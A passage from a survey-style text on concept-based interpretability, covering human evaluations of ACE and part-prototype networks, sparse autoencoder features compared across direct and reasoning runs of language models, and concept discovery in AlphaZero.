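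Ghorbani and colleagues found that people almost always preferred ACE's concepts to random segments. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) gave ACE a harder test, using a ResNet-18 on birds, cars and a group of cat and dog classes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each highlighted patch showed a relevant, identifying part of the subject and nothing else. The workers accepted 53.3% of ACE's patches. When they saw two patches from the same ACE concept, they judged them similar only 30.6% of the time.

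The two studies tested different things. A patch of asphalt can be a coherent concept for police vans, but it isn't part of a van, so it would fail Davoodi and colleagues' first test. Ghorbani and colleagues also compared against random segments, which is an easy standard to beat. The low figure for similarity is harder to explain by these differences, because examples of one concept should look alike whatever the concept is.

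### Bottleneck models built from discovered concepts

Researchers can also build a classifier on discovered concepts instead of predefined ones. One classifier described earlier freezes concepts found by NMF, and another uses concepts that GPT-4.1 names and labels. The second again relies on a list of words, although its entries are based on the network's activations.

Part-prototype networks learn their concepts during training. Each prototype is a part of a training image, such as a bird's head, and the network classifies a new image by how closely its parts resemble the prototypes. Kůr and colleagues also include these networks in their framework and classify one of them, ProtoTree, as a concept bottleneck model.

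Davoodi and colleagues compared six such networks with ACE, and the table shows four of the six. For these four, the column on matched regions gives how often people judged that a prototype and the region it matched in a new picture showed the same thing. The last column is for a task in which people saw the ten strongest prototypes for a picture and guessed the network's answer.

| Method | Patch accepted | Matched regions judged similar | Network's answer guessed |
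|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People readily accepted TesNet's prototypes as parts of a bird, car or animal, but in more than half of the matches they saw no similarity between the prototype and the matched region of the new picture. The explanation "this part looks like that head" would therefore often mislead a user about what the network matched. The high figures in the last column don't contradict this, because each prototype came with a class number, so people could guess the answer by counting numbers without understanding any of the parts. The guessing test also left out pictures for which ten prototypes didn't reproduce the network's answer.

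ProtoPool had the most trouble with short explanations. When Davoodi and colleagues kept only its ten strongest prototypes for each bird picture, its prediction stayed the same for 12% of the pictures. With 100 of its 202 prototypes, it stayed the same for 39%. Learning concepts from data therefore doesn't ensure that a person can read the explanation, and bottlenecks with learned concepts can have the same trouble with names as those trained on listed concepts.

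### Sparse autoencoder features as a vocabulary

SAEs come closest to a dictionary without labels, because a single SAE can supply thousands of features for a whole layer. Researchers usually judge SAEs by proxies, such as how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct the activations. According to Kůr and colleagues, the 2025 benchmark SAEBench found that better proxy scores do not necessarily lead to better results in practical interpretability tests.

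An SAE can be trained without concept labels, but comparing it with a labelled probe requires labels for each concept being checked. To find out whether some SAE feature detects "lamp" better than a probe does, an analyst needs pictures labelled as with or without lamps, and has to pick one feature out of thousands. If the analyst picks the feature using the same pictures used to score it, the comparison will favour the SAE.

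Finding the same features in two runs of a model also doesn't show that they affect its answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, using four sets of questions and five language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model answered each question once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. They used one SAE for both runs and compared which features were active when the model gave its answer. They then subtracted the shared features from the activations in the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

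The overlap between the two runs was generally high, but it hardly predicted the size of the drop. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median drop 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Overlap alone was therefore almost no guide to how strongly the shared features drove a particular answer.

Removing the shared features as a group did clearly lower the answer's probability, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other features had almost no effect. Removing the same number of the most strongly active features lowered it only slightly more, so the shared features may mostly be the strong ones. A control that matched the size of the change also had almost no effect, so size alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Grant and colleagues' warning about activations that never occur naturally still applies, because removing features alters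 the activations.

The models' written reasoning didn't always mention the shared features that mattered. Wang and colleagues had to describe the features in natural language to notice this.

### AlphaZero with and without a list

Researchers have studied AlphaZero both with predefined concepts and with unsupervised methods. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* started from a list of human chess concepts and used linear probes to look for them in the network's layers. The rationale was that if human concepts could not be predicted from the activations, the network's calculations would probably remain opaque to further study. The list was therefore used partly to test whether further study was worthwhile.

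After finding that many human concepts were predictable, the researchers factorised the activations with NMF. They present this as a complement to the probes because the results are "not tied to pre-existing human concepts". But the factors are unnamed, so a chess player has to interpret each one by looking at the positions where it is strong. The player is likely to recognise a familiar idea and may dismiss an unfamiliar one as noise. In that case, the player's vocabulary limits which concepts are identified, even without a predefined list.

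Schut and colleagues searched for concepts that a human list would miss. They showed that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, so a list compiled from human play could not have included them. They searched without labels and used earlier stages of AlphaZero's training to select complex positions.

Their test with four grandmasters also didn't require naming the concepts, because the players studied example positions and then only had to choose moves closer to AlphaZero's. Of the methods here, this one most clearly escapes a fixed vocabulary, but it has limits besides its reliance on directions. Schut and colleagues note that one plan may contain several concepts. A grandmaster who improves may therefore have learned something other than the concept the researchers isolated.

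The test also depends on AlphaZero being the stronger player, so that moving towards its choices counts as learning. People already recognise bedrooms well and wouldn't expect to improve by studying a bedroom classifier. For most image networks, researchers still need someone to look at the examples and say what they have in common.
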